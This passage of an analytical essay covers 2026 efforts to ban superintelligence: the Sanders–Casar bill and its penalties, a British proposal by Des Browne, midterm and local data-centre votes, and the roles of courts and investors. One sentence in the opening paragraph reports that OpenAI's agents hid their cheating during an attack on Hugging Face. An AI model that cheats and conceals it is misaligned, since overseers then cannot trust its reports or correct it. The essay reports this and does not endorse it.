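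The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction (Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack, so a strict regulator might conclude that some existing models fall under the ban.

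A temporary pause would apply to AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Companies could not train or modify such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, one of the most discrediting comparisons available in American law.

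The bill's known supporters in Congress are on the left. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was among the original House sponsors, and The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* names Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among those promoting it. Two employees of AI companies also endorsed it by name, both citing danger. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). The other, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, had worried in July about contributing to the race.

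Even some campaigners did not fully support the proposal. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and cost reductions for families. Casar replied, in effect, that the pause would not affect most AI, though that would not reassure a company hoping to cure cancer with a larger model.

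Neither version of the bill had left committee by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Sanders intends to reintroduce the legislation then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat supported the ban, it would need up to 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives.

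The industry has also moved towards accepting limits, though not a ban. On 30 November OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, and said that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold (Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*). They accepted the burden of proof, at least on paper, and asked for shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. But limits that rise as safeguards improve are a plan for reaching superintelligence, and a ban like the one Sanders wants would end that plan.

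### A British ban

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes that the UK first ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He thinks Britain is well placed to do this because it held the first AI safety summit and set up the first state institute to test advanced models. That institute relies on companies' cooperation, so it could not stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

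A national ban would matter more in Britain than in most countries, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the work abroad, and Browne accepts that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. He argues that a global ban is in every state's interest, since no government gains from a technology that nobody can control. His argument holds only if governments share his belief that nobody could control it. A government that expected to control it would think it had something to lose from a ban.

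The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI, a much weaker demand than prohibition. Browne was retiring from the House of Lords when he made his case, so he will not be there to vote for it. His argument rests entirely on security. He accuses AI executives of obscuring the risk to avoid regulation, but he does not suggest that they should be ashamed of pursuing superintelligence.

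### What did voters decide in November 2026?

Democrats won the House and flipped seven Republican Senate seats in the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. The next day, Ansari asked her party to put a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda.

Other issues were the main causes of the midterm results. Nearly nine in ten voters told exit pollsters that the cost of living was a crucial or major factor in their vote (Cyprus Mail, *US midterms*, 2026). In another survey, voters named the economy, health care and the war with Iran as their top issues (News India Times, *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio*).

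The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. These findings can both be true because a voter has only one top issue but may have many major factors. For example, someone who cares most about grocery prices can also dislike the data centre that is raising her electricity bill.

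The clearest votes on AI-related issues were local. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests that touched on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose the centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

Sanders treated such results as a mandate. In his Senate speech of 2 December, he cited 46 of 47 communities (evidently using a different count) in support of pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. The local measures don't establish support for either policy, because voters in 2026 answered questions about construction, whereas voters in ten states in 1982 answered a question about the nuclear freeze itself. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial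 superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes much of the opposition to utility bills and noise.

The two subjects are somewhat connected, though none of the evidence is specific to superintelligence. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good were also more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. In focus groups, Buchanan heard objections that went beyond noise, with people calling data centres "soulless" and worrying about surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angrier about a world slipping out of their control than about any one thing AI had done.

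Individual races provide little more evidence, and no major race was decided by the issue of a ban on superintelligence. Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his winning Senate campaign in Ohio. Abdul El-Sayed, who had called for a pause in frontier development, won in Michigan, but Democrats also won in Kansas and South Carolina, where the national swing seems enough to explain the results.

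### Elections, recruitment, courts and investors

Public opinion has had its largest effect on elections. Governors and senators who ignored AI two years ago now have positions on it, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that well-funded pro-AI groups had struggled to turn their spending into victories. Local votes could also slow the pursuit of superintelligence unintentionally, since rejecting a data centre over noise removes as much computing power as rejecting it over fear of extinction. But a company turned away over noise has no reason to feel ashamed of pursuing superintelligence, and it can build elsewhere.

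Recruitment has changed much less. Persily described Stanford students, including skilled programmers, as worried about losing their careers to AI. Students with that worry may even be keener to join the companies building it. Coxon's resignation remains unusual, and the endorsements by Uribe and Scholz show that some employees favour a ban while still working for the companies it would restrict.

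Courts give the American public a direct role, because juries decide many claims for damages. Lawsuits eventually became expensive for cigarette companies, and a series of large verdicts could do the same for careless AI developers. Persily thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. Courts usually require a plaintiff who has already been injured, and nobody can sue over a superintelligence that does not exist. Verdicts about today's products could therefore stigmatise negligence without stigmatising the pursuit of superintelligence.

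Investors have reacted to voters only because voters can delay projects. Doubts about future data centres were one reason for the weaker enthusiasm around OpenAI's last funding round, but no large fund is known to have followed ABP's example and excluded companies for pursuing superintelligence. ABP could cite a treaty that 122 states had adopted, while a pension trustee who wanted to sell AI shares on principle could cite only the polls, the October statement and a bill in committee.
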